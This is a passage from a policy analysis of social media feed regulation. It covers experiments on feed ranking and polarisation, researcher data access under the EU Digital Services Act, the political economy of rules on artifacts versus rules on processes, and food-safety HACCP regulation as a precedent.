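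people per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect size)²

With that many people, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. The 16 comes from rounding 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 to the 80 percent chance of detection.

| Effect in standard deviations | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 |
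| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 |

An effect of 0.05 standard deviations can still matter. If half of a platform's users score above a certain level of hostility towards their opponents, an increase of that size would raise the share to about 52 percent, which is two million more people on a platform with 100 million users.

Researchers can use smaller groups if they also survey everyone beforehand. When the earlier answers correlate with the later ones at 0.9, adjusting for them reduces the 6,400 needed to about 1,200. This helps more with stable attitudes, such as party loyalty, than with moods that vary from week to week.

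Rare harms are much harder to detect. Suppose a feed worsens the mental health of one user in a hundred by a full standard deviation and leaves everyone else unaffected. The average effect is 0.01 standard deviations, so an experiment would need 160,000 people in each group to detect it reliably, even though the harm to those few users is severe. A platform can assign a million users to each version of its feed, enough to detect an effect of 0.004, but few outsiders can recruit even 10,000.

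Because of personalisation, two teenagers who each spend an hour a day on TikTok may see entirely different videos, so a survey that asks about hours of use reveals little about what either of them saw.

### Experiments with and without the platform

The largest published experiments on feeds needed Meta's cooperation. During the 2020 US election, academics and company researchers changed what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. In one study, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Three other studies in the series reduced reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. In *The Prosocial Ranking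 Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues describe all four studies as finding null effects on political attitudes, including polarisation.

Michael Wagner, an academic who was the project's independent rapporteur, called the arrangement "independence by permission". In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed Facebook's algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation. People in the comparison group therefore saw an unusual version of the feed for part of the study.

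In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users to stay on an assigned feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic one were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their answers to all the questions on policy and current news, combined in an index, were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect on people who had previously used the algorithmic one.

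The researchers suggest that the algorithm had a lasting effect on whom people followed. Participants who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. If so, the 2020 experiments on Meta's platforms came too late to detect it, because they turned the algorithm off for people who had already used it for years.

The result on X is less certain than the explanation suggests. By the rule of thumb, detecting an effect of 0.12 takes about 1,100 people per group, and the switch-on comparison had about 600. When studies that small detect an effect, they tend to overestimate its size. The switch-off comparison had about 1,900 people per group, enough to detect an effect of that size reliably. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the others in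 ways the survey did not capture.

Researchers can also rearrange the feed on the user's own computer. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X with 1,256 participants during the 2024 presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Their browser extension intercepted the feed before it appeared and sent it to a language model, which scored each political post on eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. A post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile.

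The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024) describes two experiments on X. After three days with no change, one pushed hostile posts down for a week and the other added more. Relative to the comparison group, participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. About three quarters noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the warming of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

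Stray and colleagues extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months from September 2024. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and another added news from credible sources. On average, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on well-being or news knowledge, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, but time on X rose by 0.32, so a less divisive feed does not necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform.

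The polarisation result passed the 5 percent test, but it was one of ten main outcomes. If nothing had changed and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40 percent chance that at least one passed the test. The result is more credible because the estimates for all five alternatives point in the same direction and the earlier experiment on X also found less hostility.

### Why the results differ

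The experiments tested different changes to the feed. A chronological feed changes the whole mix of posts, so it can remove some divisive material while adding more from the angry accounts that a person already follows. The reranking experiment on X targeted only hostile posts, which made up about a tenth of participants' feeds beforehand. The extension cut exposure to them by 91 percent.

The outcomes differed too. Gauthier and colleagues found that views on current events, such as the war in Ukraine, shifted, but they found no change in party loyalty or affective polarisation (people's dislike of the other party relative to their own). They suggest that these attitudes are too rigid to change much in a few weeks. Rigidity cannot be the whole explanation, because Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings towards the other party in seven days.

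The length of the studies does not fully explain their different results either, since three months on Meta's chronological feed had no detectable effect. A short experiment may measure a reaction that soon fades. In the seven-day study, the changes in anger and sadness appeared in answers to questions placed inside the feed but not in the survey taken afterwards. The six-month study was better able to detect lasting effects, and it found small ones.

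None of these experiments could show what happens when a platform changes everyone's feed at once. Professional creators would adapt to the new ranking, and users would share different things with their friends. Stray and colleagues expect both responses to increase the benefit of a less divisive feed. But creators do not always respond as a platform intends. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates the effects of a June 2016 change that favoured posts from friends and family, by comparing what followed with a statistical forecast of what would have happened without it. Pages, the accounts of organisations and public figures, posted more political content after the change. However, a presidential campaign was under way at the time, and a forecast cannot easily separate the campaign's influence from the ranking change's.

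### What outsiders can find out without the company

Researchers who lack a platform's cooperation have several ways to study a feed.

| Method | What it provides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | The software's response to scripted behaviour | Any effect on a person |
| Data donation | A record of what volunteers saw | People who don't volunteer, and posts the software passed over |
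| Browser tools | What people saw, and their reactions to a changed feed | Phone apps |
| Simulation from public data | An estimate of how attention would shift | Posts that people read without reacting |
| Court disclosure | Internal documents and individual records | Most users, and questions nobody has sued over |

Test accounts give a researcher the most control. Amnesty International could give 12 accounts known viewing histories, and Ali and colleagues used similar control when they bought advertisements that differed in only one respect. But a script that always watches sad videos to the end can only show where the software would lead a perfectly consistent viewer. A real teenager might get bored and close the app much earlier.

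Donated data come from real people, but those who donate may be unusual. Volunteers have to care enough about the research to hand over a private record, and someone whose history is embarrassing has a reason to refuse. Even a small technical task puts people off. Gauthier and colleagues offered extra money to participants who ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 784 ran the extension.

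*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a simulation, which needs no volunteers, to estimate what would happen if X users moved to a chronological feed. It treats a user as a follower of any prominent account that the user reposted in the previous month, so it misses followers who regularly read an account but never repost it. In the simulation, people engage less on average and spread their attention more evenly across accounts they already know.

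Court disclosure can reveal what outside methods cannot, including what a company's own staff knew, but it is slow. Meta handed over the posts in Molly Russell's case nearly five years after her death. Lawyers also choose which documents to request, and they look for evidence that helps their side.

The companies' own experiments would fill many of these gaps, because platforms constantly try new features on randomly chosen users. Researchers have asked for those results, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which contains notes on a September lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. A chatbot is easier to test from outside than a platform in one respect, since a researcher can hold the conversation and keep the transcript.

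### CrowdTangle and the European right to data

Outsiders have lost some of their access to social media data. X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and researchers follow public posts as they spread on Facebook and Instagram. CrowdTangle counted reactions and shares but did not record what appeared in anyone's feed, so it was more useful for studying popular posts than for studying how the platforms ranked them. Its closure made even public posts harder to study.

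In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to check independently whether measures such as the time limits in Meta's settlement work. According to Gardener's *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (2026), she was the lead author of a British taskforce's report, which concluded that researchers still face significant barriers to the data they need.

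The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest platforms. Under Article 40(12), researchers can request public data from the company. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, which can include personalised recommendation histories and internal documents, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre. An outsider would need a set of recommendation histories to detect the growth in the doubling feed.

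To use Article 40(4), researchers apply to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform is based decides. For most large platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. It checks whether the applicants are independent of commercial interests, need the data to study a systemic risk and can keep it secure. If they qualify, it can issue what the law firm Matheson describes as a "reasoned request", which requires the platform to provide the data.

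In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's failed attempt to get data from TikTok. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their request included posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 on five of seven grounds. Although the team worked at two Dutch universities, it failed to prove that its members were researchers because its documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

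Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had treated the application like a research grant proposal, when it was a legal procedure for which they needed help from their universities' lawyers and security staff. They also defend strict vetting for data this sensitive. The Cambridge Analytica affair supports their view, since the company obtained its Facebook data through an academic's personality quiz.

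Other applicants had fared no better by the autumn. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026), and an official said at about the same time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Weller said in a lecture on 16 September, nearly eleven months after the portal opened, that no request under Article 40(4) had been approved.

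Approval may not determine what data a researcher receives. The Act does not define "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms have used this gap to limit the term to anonymised totals in predefined datasets. Totals would be of little use for studying the doubling feed, because the platform's average hides what happens to a few users.

The right to public data has been enforced more strongly, as the European Commission has already fined X and accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress. The scope of both rights is also growing. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of the largest services, as Peers notes. It classified ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for large AI services.

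The Commission can demand documents itself, so it does not have to wait for academic research. Its long investigation of TikTok's "rabbit hole" effect suggests that poor evidence makes a process harder to regulate, but not impossible.

### Whether small effects explain the wait

A more respectable reason regulators may have left feeds alone is that the measured effects are small. This explanation has some merit for political attitudes. The Meta studies found no effect, the six-month experiment found an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, and the larger shift came from one platform, X, in one summer. A legislator who had read these studies could reasonably decide that ranking was not the main threat to democracy.

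The dates do not fit the explanation well. The null results from large experiments appeared in 2023. Germany had chosen to regulate posts in 2017, before anyone had run experiments of this size, and the EU adopted its duties on ranking in 2022. California passed its law on minors' feeds in 2024, after the null results were public. Before 2023, regulators could have cited a lack of proof, but they had no good evidence that the effects were small.

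The experiments also recruited adults and focused mainly on politics, while most recent regulatory action on feeds concerns children's mental health. Two of the experiments found no effect on adults' well-being, but a 13-year-old who is already unhappy may respond differently, and an average across thousands of adults could not reveal a severe effect on a few people like her.

Legislators have not held artifacts to the same standard. American states began to ban election deepfakes in 2019, when hardly anyone had measured whether such videos changed votes. Courts can apply the bans without that evidence, by examining the video. If small or unknown effects justified delaying a rule, legislators should have delayed these bans too.

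Rules on processes can apply without proof of harm. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess "actual or foreseeable negative effects" of their services, so a regulator can act on a risk before anyone has measured the harm. Meta's housing settlement caps the gap between the audience eligible to see an ad and the audience that actually sees it, without requiring proof that a particular renter lost a home. Enforcing either rule still requires data from the company, but not an experiment with 6,400 people in each group.

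The small effects are more useful as a guide to remedies. The Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling. This option may have little effect on adults who already use the algorithm, since those who switched to a chronological feed in the experiments on Meta's platforms and X kept their political views. A teenager who starts on a chronological feed hasn't followed accounts that an algorithm suggested, so she is more like the X users who had never switched the algorithm on. No one has yet run that experiment with teenagers.

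## Why legal definitions, agency powers and interests favour artifacts

A legislator with proof that a feed harms teenagers would still have to write a rule about it. A rule needs an object (the thing it covers), a trigger (the fact that makes it apply) and a responsible party (whoever has to obey it). In a ban on election deepfakes, the object is a fake recording of a candidate, the trigger is its publication shortly before a vote, and the responsible party is the person who published it.

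The doubling feed is harder to fit into a rule. The rule would have to cover a sequence of videos that differs for every user. A legislator could set the trigger at 10 percent sad clips, which the feed passes in the fourth round, but someone would have to decide whether a video of a funeral counts as sad. The result also depends on the user who watched the clips, the makers who uploaded lawful videos, and the company that designed the software.

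Generative AI adds more parties. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) lists the technology's generality and adaptability as reasons it makes "a poor regulatory target", and also points to its distributed structure. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third offer it to the public. But if someone posts a fake image made with that model, a prosecutor can still charge the person who posted it.

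### Words made for older things

Most existing law works well for new technology. As Bennett Moses (2007) points out in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, nobody doubts that traffic rules apply to cars with electric windows. She also cites a Massachusetts court that accepted a typed name at the end of an email as a signature, because earlier courts had accepted one at the end of a telegram. The comparison was easy because a judge can read both messages. Ranking formulas have no equally close counterpart. The majority in *Force v. Facebook* likened ranking to a publisher's decisions about placement, while some critics compare feeds to slot machines.

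New technology can also split a familiar category. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses gives the example of in vitro fertilisation. Before it existed, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother, so a law could refer to "the mother" without defining the term. Afterwards, the birth mother and the genetic mother could be different women. Regulators sometimes stretch a category instead, as the European Commission did when it classified ChatGPT as a search engine.

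A law that names a device is clear but can quickly become outdated. Congress designed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which at the time meant copying onto digital tape. People later did most of their copying over the internet, which the Act did not cover.

Drafters can avoid this problem by describing a result instead of a device, but their wording loses some clarity as it becomes more general. Bennett Moses illustrates this trade-off with car brakes. The last column of the table applies the same steps to a feed.

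| What the rule specifies | Brakes | Feeds |
|---|---|---|
| A device | Fit anti-lock brakes | Turn off autoplay |
| A measured result | Stop within a set distance on a wet road | Keep any one theme below a set share of a user's feed |
| The ultimate goal | Act so as to preserve human life | Prevent serious harm to users' well-being |

An official can easily check for anti-lock brakes, but a rule that requires them excludes any better kind of brake. A test of stopping distance allows every kind of brake, though it would still wrongly fail an imaginary car that bounced harmlessly off obstacles. A duty to preserve life covers every technology but gives manufacturers little idea of how to build a car. For feeds, too, a rule based on a measured result is clear and allows some flexibility. But an official can check for autoplay on any phone, whereas checking how much of users' feeds one theme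 takes up requires their viewing records.

Bennett Moses has long argued that technology is the wrong thing to regulate. *Regulating the new* (Leenes, 2026) quotes her view that lawyers should ask how existing law ought to change as people's activities and relationships change. Leenes illustrates the reason with railways, which required uniform time across regions where each town had kept its own, and where Pittsburgh at one point had six different times. An inspector could have examined every part of a locomotive without predicting the need for uniform time.

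Coglianese similarly advises regulators to study a problem and the "causal pathways" that lead to it. In the doubling feed, the pathway runs from watching time to the choice of the next batch. This advice helps officials decide what to worry about, but it helps the drafter less, because "a change in how people receive information" is even vaguer than "a feed".

### The situation a rule assumes

Rules also depend on unwritten facts. Kaminski (2021), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, borrows the term "imagined regulatory scene" from the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel. It means the typical situation that lawmakers and judges have in mind when they write or interpret a rule. New technology can change that situation while the words of the law stay the same.

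Kaminski's main example is photography. In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis called for a legal right to privacy in response to instant photographs and the gossip press. Before then, the law had little need to stop people from circulating pictures of others' private lives, because drawing someone from memory took time and skill, the picture had little market, and neighbours could shun a gossip. People later got used to cameras, partly because they could put up a fence or confront the photographer. A drone can fly over the fence, and its operator may be too far away to confront.

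The 2002 election law rested on a scene of this kind, in which rivals could see any political advertisement on television. They had this access because making a separate television advertisement for every household would have cost too much, not because a rule gave it to them. Kaminski cites the legal scholar Harry Surden, who calls such a barrier a "latent structural constraint", a practical limit that protects people although nobody intended it to. Online targeting removed the barrier without making anything in the statute false.

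This helps explain why officials spent so long on disclaimers. Advertisements continued on the internet, so the Federal Election Commission could apply its existing rule about what they had to include. It had no existing rule about rivals' access, because broadcasting had provided that access automatically.

Kaminski also sets out objections to this style of argument. It can make the past look better balanced than it was, and different people may imagine different scenes. An opponent can also ask why the law should restrict a new technology when it tolerated a similar older one, such as the different letters that campaigns posted to different households for decades. The best reply is that each extra version of a letter took work to write and print, while software can tailor an advertisement at almost no cost.

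### One system, several agencies

In *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), Crootof and Ard argue that new technologies keep raising the same few legal questions. For example, a court may have to decide whether the speed limit applies to a self-driving car, and legislators may then ask whether it should. A limit meant to allow for slow human reactions may be unnecessary for a computer, but one meant to save fuel still makes sense. Someone also has to decide which institution should answer these questions. Courts cannot make general laws, legislatures lack the expertise of agencies, and a road safety agency may know little about robotics.

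Choosing an institution to regulate a process is especially difficult because legislators usually define an agency's powers by subject. Crootof and Ard mention the modern John Deere tractor, whose software may fall under ten or more federal agencies, leaving the manufacturer with too many regulators. A process can also have no regulator of its own, when each agency has power over only one of its outputs.

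Meta's advertising system, for example, uses the same software to deliver advertisements for homes, jobs and loans. In the United States, the Department of Housing and Urban Development handles complaints about housing discrimination, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission deals with jobs, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is among the agencies that deal with credit. The 2022 settlement came out of a housing case, so its limits on skewed delivery bind Meta only for housing advertisements. Meta's voluntary correction for jobs and credit worked less well.

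The lack of a binding target may not be the only reason for the weaker results. But the harm does not justify the different treatment, since missing out on a job can hurt a person as much as missing out on a flat. None of the three agencies was responsible for supervising the delivery system as a whole.

Legislators can create an agency to oversee a process that they cannot monitor themselves. Crootof and Ard write that Congress in the 1880s wanted to control unfair railway rates but lacked the economic expertise and could not monitor the companies continuously. Some members also doubted that courts could respond quickly enough case by case. Congress therefore set up the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. A single railway rate was an artifact that any customer could read, but unfair treatment appeared only when someone compared different customers' rates. An inspector of advertising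 delivery has to make much the same comparison across audiences.

### Who gains from each kind of rule

Legislators also have personal reasons to prefer visible results. The political scientist David Mayhew argued in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) that members of Congress seek re-election partly by taking popular positions and by claiming credit for things that voters can trace to them. A ban on sexual deepfakes lets them do both. A legislator who prevents a feed from showing users more and more sad videos has no visible result to claim credit for, because those users never know what they would have seen.

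Research on natural disasters suggests that voters reward visible action more than less visible work. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Voters often don't notice good preparation, but everyone has seen the flood that relief follows. The paper did not cover technology, where voters may respond differently.

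Legislators also vote for process rules, so credit-claiming cannot explain everything. In July 2024 the US Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3. It would have required platforms to take reasonable care that design features such as infinite scroll and personalised recommendations did not harm minors. The House did not vote on the bill before that Congress ended, and some House leaders cited concerns about free speech.

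Industry opposition is another explanation. Crootof and Ard draw on public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics. When a harm is spread thinly across the public and the profits go to a few companies, the companies have more reason to organise than the public does. Scientists recognised the health risks of leaded petrol in the 1920s, but industry lobbyists delayed regulation for more than 50 years. By contrast, about a year after deepfakes entered public awareness, Congress passed a law requiring the Director of National Intelligence to notify congressional committees of foreign deepfakes aimed at American politics. Crootof and Ard call it "self-protective" because politicians were the expected victims.

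Leaded petrol also shows that visibility explains only part of how policymakers respond to technology. The lead was an artifact that a chemist could find in any sample, yet regulation took half a century. Legislators acted faster on deepfakes partly because deepfakes could harm them and few powerful companies stood to lose from regulation.

Platforms have a financial reason to prefer rules on users' content to rules on their own design. Removing a fake image costs a company little, but ranking posts differently could reduce the time people spend on the service and therefore its advertising revenue. The companies' public positions partly fit this incentive. In The Washington Post in March 2019, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called for new regulation of harmful content, election integrity, privacy and data portability, but did not include the ranking of lawful posts.

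In 2025 Meta, Google and TikTok supported the Take It Down Act, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. The House passed it 409 to 2. But NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, opposed the Kids Online Safety Act and sued to block California's law on minors' feeds. OpenAI made a similar distinction in August 2024, when it supported a California bill to label AI-generated content and opposed another that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans. It argued that the federal government should set safety rules for those models.

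Other company positions fit this pattern less well. Microsoft, Snap and X endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, and Facebook objected to Germany's 2017 law on removing posts. Companies also disagree about who should be responsible. Since 2023, Meta has urged legislators to make app stores obtain parents' approval for teenagers' downloads. Google, which runs one of the two main stores, accused Meta of trying to offload its own responsibilities.

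Companies can also ask for regulation that suits them. Leenes notes that Uber and Google both called for new rules on their industries, meaning rules "to their advantage". Evidence about lobbying is limited, however, because American lobbying reports name the bills a company discussed but not which side it took. Researchers therefore have to rely on what companies choose to announce, which shows what the companies wanted but not whether they changed any legislator's mind.

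A company can reduce the burden of a law by lobbying to change it or by avoiding it, a distinction *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) takes from the legal scholar Tim Wu. Companies can avoid rules that cover only a single feature. Instagram, for example, showed an "all caught up" message with more posts below it, which would have satisfied a law that required only the message.

### The case for rules on artifacts

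The best defence of artifact rules does not depend on politics. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow, distinguishes rules from standards by when officials decide the content of the law. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because officials set the limit before people drive, whereas a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what counts as excessive.

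A rule takes more effort to write than a standard but less to apply, so it saves effort overall when similar cases arise often. Suppose a rule takes 100 units of effort to write and 1 to apply in each case, while a standard takes 10 to write and 4 to apply. After 30 cases, both have taken 130 units, and from then on the rule takes less. Rules suit artifacts because artifacts usually exist in large numbers and resemble one another, but the EU's heaviest duties on feeds apply to a small number of very different services, which favours a standard.

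Regulators can combine rules and standards with either kind of object, as examples from advertising and feeds show.

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | Disclose who paid for a political advertisement | Do not mislead consumers |
| Process | Keep the variance by sex at or below 10 percent for 91.7 percent of housing advertisements | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against systemic risks |

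A law's clarity therefore depends on its form as well as on what it regulates. Meta's housing settlement is as precise as any rule about a disclaimer. But someone first had to invent a measure of variance and collect the data for it, whereas anyone can look for a disclaimer. Where no such measure exists, drafters tend to use a standard instead. Companies then have to guess what it means, which is Morgan's complaint about the Digital Services Act.

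Rules about artifacts are also less intrusive. An official can judge a false advertisement from the advertisement alone, but may need people's viewing histories to judge a feed, and those histories can reveal their health, religion or politics.

Artifact rules can also be harder to abuse. If a government bans a particular item, its publisher knows about the ban and can challenge it in court. A government with power over ranking could push its critics' posts down the feed without removing any, and the critics might never find out. This argument is weaker than it appears, because a ban on content requires officials to judge what people say, whereas a daily time limit affects a government's critics and supporters alike.

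Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, is sceptical of both kinds of special rule. He argues that legislators cannot gather enough information to govern a fast-changing technology in detail, and that large companies will shape the rules in their own favour. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, for example, the small network Bluesky left the state. Dickinson would rely mainly on general law, such as fraud, contract and injury law.

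The Los Angeles verdict partly supports him, because the jury applied ordinary negligence law to infinite scroll without waiting for a statute. But a user who sues has to prove her own injury, and few people will do that over a small harm shared with millions of others. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* reaches almost the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty and recommends modular rules with several triggers and continuous monitoring. Such rules could adapt to a changing process only if regulators could observe it.

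### An invented comparison

A simple calculation shows how much a rule's effect depends on what regulators can observe. Suppose a technology causes 100 units of harm. One possible rule covers its outputs, and another covers the process behind them. Assume detecting a violation prevents the harm.

net benefit = (harm × share the rule reaches × detection rate) − cost

| Rule | Share of harm it reaches | Detection rate | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
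|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output rule | 30% | 90% | 27 | 5 | 22 |
| Process rule, poor access | 80% | 20% | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Process rule, better access | 80% | 50% | 40 | 10 | 30 |

The output rule is the better choice when access is poor, even though it reaches less than half as much of the harm as the process rule. The process rule becomes the better choice once the detection rate passes 40 percent. At 50 percent, the government could spend up to 8 more on access before the process rule lost its advantage.

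Governments can also adopt both rules. Suppose the process rule also covers the harm that the output rule covers, and each rule detects violations independently. With poor access, the two rules together have a net benefit of 22.6, so adding the process rule to the output rule gains only 0.6. With better access, the combined net benefit is 38.5, a gain of 16.5.

The result also depends on how much of the harm comes from the outputs. If the output rule covered less than about 12 percent of the harm, the process rule would be better even with poor access. A ban on unlawful clips covers none of the harm in the doubling feed, so it would produce a net loss of 5. For a sexual deepfake, close to 100 percent of the harm comes from the image, so a rule on the image makes sense however well regulators understand the software that spread it.

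Legislators who start with artifacts are therefore often choosing sensibly, particularly when the artifact does most of the harm or when regulators have little access to the process. But treating poor access as permanent is a mistake, because the detection rate depends partly on which records companies must keep and who may see them, and legislators can change both. If they wait for better evidence before requiring those records, the rate may stay at 20 percent and the output rule will keep looking better.

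The calculation does not justify dividing oversight of Meta's delivery system among housing, employment and credit agencies. That division reflects the order in which Congress passed its discrimination laws, and it makes the process harder to supervise without making any output rule cheaper. Lobbying can also distort the choice between process and output rules. A company's lost revenue is a real cost of a process rule, but legislators may give it too much weight when the company is at the hearing and most of the people who would benefit do not know the rule affects them.

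## Cases in which regulators did govern a process

Regulators in several older fields have gained the access they need to enforce rules about processes. In the 1990s, American officials began to check how food plants control hazards, and after the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors began to monitor the financial system as a whole. EU law governs how organisations handle personal data and treats some crops differently because of how developers made them. Some of these rules have worked much better than others.

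### From inspecting meat to inspecting the plant

In 1993 undercooked hamburgers from the American restaurant chain Jack in the Box killed four children and made more than 700 people ill, according to *History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide*. The cause was a strain of *E. coli*, a bacterium that the old inspections by sight and smell could not detect.

The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which inspects meat and poultry for the Department of Agriculture, responded with a new rule, *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996). In it, FSIS estimated that contaminated meat and poultry caused as many as 4,000 deaths and 5 million illnesses a year. The agency also complained that some plants assumed they could sell anything in which the inspector had found no problem.

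Laboratory tests on finished meat can detect bacteria, but they rarely catch an uncommon fault. Suppose one hamburger in 1,000 is contaminated and an inspector tests 60 chosen at random:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 5.8%

The inspector would miss the problem about 94 percent of the time. To find it 95 percent of the time, she would have to test about 3,000 hamburgers. Real sampling is harder still because, as Coglianese and Lazer point out, contamination can vary widely within one batch, and plants sometimes have to ship perishable food before the results come back.

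NASA had developed an alternative in the 1960s to keep astronauts' food safe, according to *The Importance of Hazard Analysis by Critical Control Point*. The method, called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), focuses on the steps at which food can become dangerous. The table applies its seven principles to a hypothetical factory that makes cooked hamburgers.

| Principle | What the factory does |
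|---|---|
| Analyse the hazards | Lists *E. coli* in raw beef as a likely danger |
| Find the critical control points | Picks the oven, because heat kills the bacteria |
| Set critical limits | Requires the centre of each hamburger to reach 70°C |
| Monitor | Records the temperature of every batch |
| Plan corrections | Holds back any batch below 70°C and repairs the oven |
| Keep records | Stores the temperature logs for inspectors |
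| Verify | Checks the thermometers and confirms that 70°C is hot enough |

An inspector who reads a firm's logs can discover that an oven failed last Tuesday night, even if every hamburger from that shift looks normal. The firm chooses its own control points and limits, but it has to justify them and is responsible for the result.

FSIS applied the rule to large plants in January 1998 and to the smallest in January 2000. Inspectors still examined carcasses, slaughterhouses had to test for *E. coli*, and the rule limited how often *Salmonella* could turn up in raw products. A federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the *Salmonella* limits exceeded the department's powers, partly because they covered bacteria already on the meat when it reached the plant.

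Although 89 years had passed since the first inspection law, the rule on meat containing this strain of *E. coli* came only two years before the rule on the process. Louis, Weller and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracking Illnesses Caused by Four Foodborne Pathogens Over Four Decades* that FSIS classified raw ground beef containing the dangerous strain as adulterated in 1994. Scientific bodies had recommended HACCP for more than 25 years before the process rule, so the outbreak gave an existing proposal the kind of policy window that Kingdon described.

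### Whether hazard analysis made food safer

Contamination fell after plants adopted the method. Coglianese and Lazer report that *Salmonella* became about 10 to 60 percent less common, depending on the type of meat. Between 1996 and 2001, the combined rate of illness from seven bacteria tracked by federal health officials fell by 23 percent. These before-and-after comparisons cannot separate the rule's effect from the effects of other changes, such as better cooking at home.

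Hospital records are less encouraging. Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009), in *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*, analysed 27,790 admissions of people aged 65 or over between 1991 and 2004. Nationally, the admission rate fell at almost exactly the same pace before and after the start of 1997. The decline sped up in the Pacific states but stopped in a group of southern states including Alabama and Mississippi. The study had no comparison group, so admissions might have risen without the rule. It also treated 1997 as the turning point, although many plants did not have to comply until later.

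In 2001, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a separate rule on fruit and vegetable juice, which allowed a better test. In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, Minor and Parrett (2017) compared the change in a regulated group with the change in an unregulated one (a difference-in-differences method) and estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year.

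The early gains in meat safety have not continued everywhere. Louis and colleagues found no detectable change in *Salmonella* infections since 2016–2018, and increases in three other infections. Newer laboratory tests, which detect cases that doctors used to miss, may account for part of this.

In April 2025 FSIS withdrew a proposal to reduce *Salmonella* in raw poultry. The proposal would have banned the sale of products above certain levels of contamination and required slaughterhouses to write procedures for preventing it, according to CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry*. The agency dropped the product limits along with the process rules, so a preference for visible outputs cannot explain the decision.

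### When management-based regulation suits

HACCP is the best-known example of the planning rules that Coglianese and Lazer called management-based regulation. The table gives their advice on when to use these rules and when to use other kinds.

| | Firms are alike and stable | Firms differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is easy to measure | Rules on equipment or results | Rules on results |
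| Harm is hard to measure | Rules on equipment | Rules on management |

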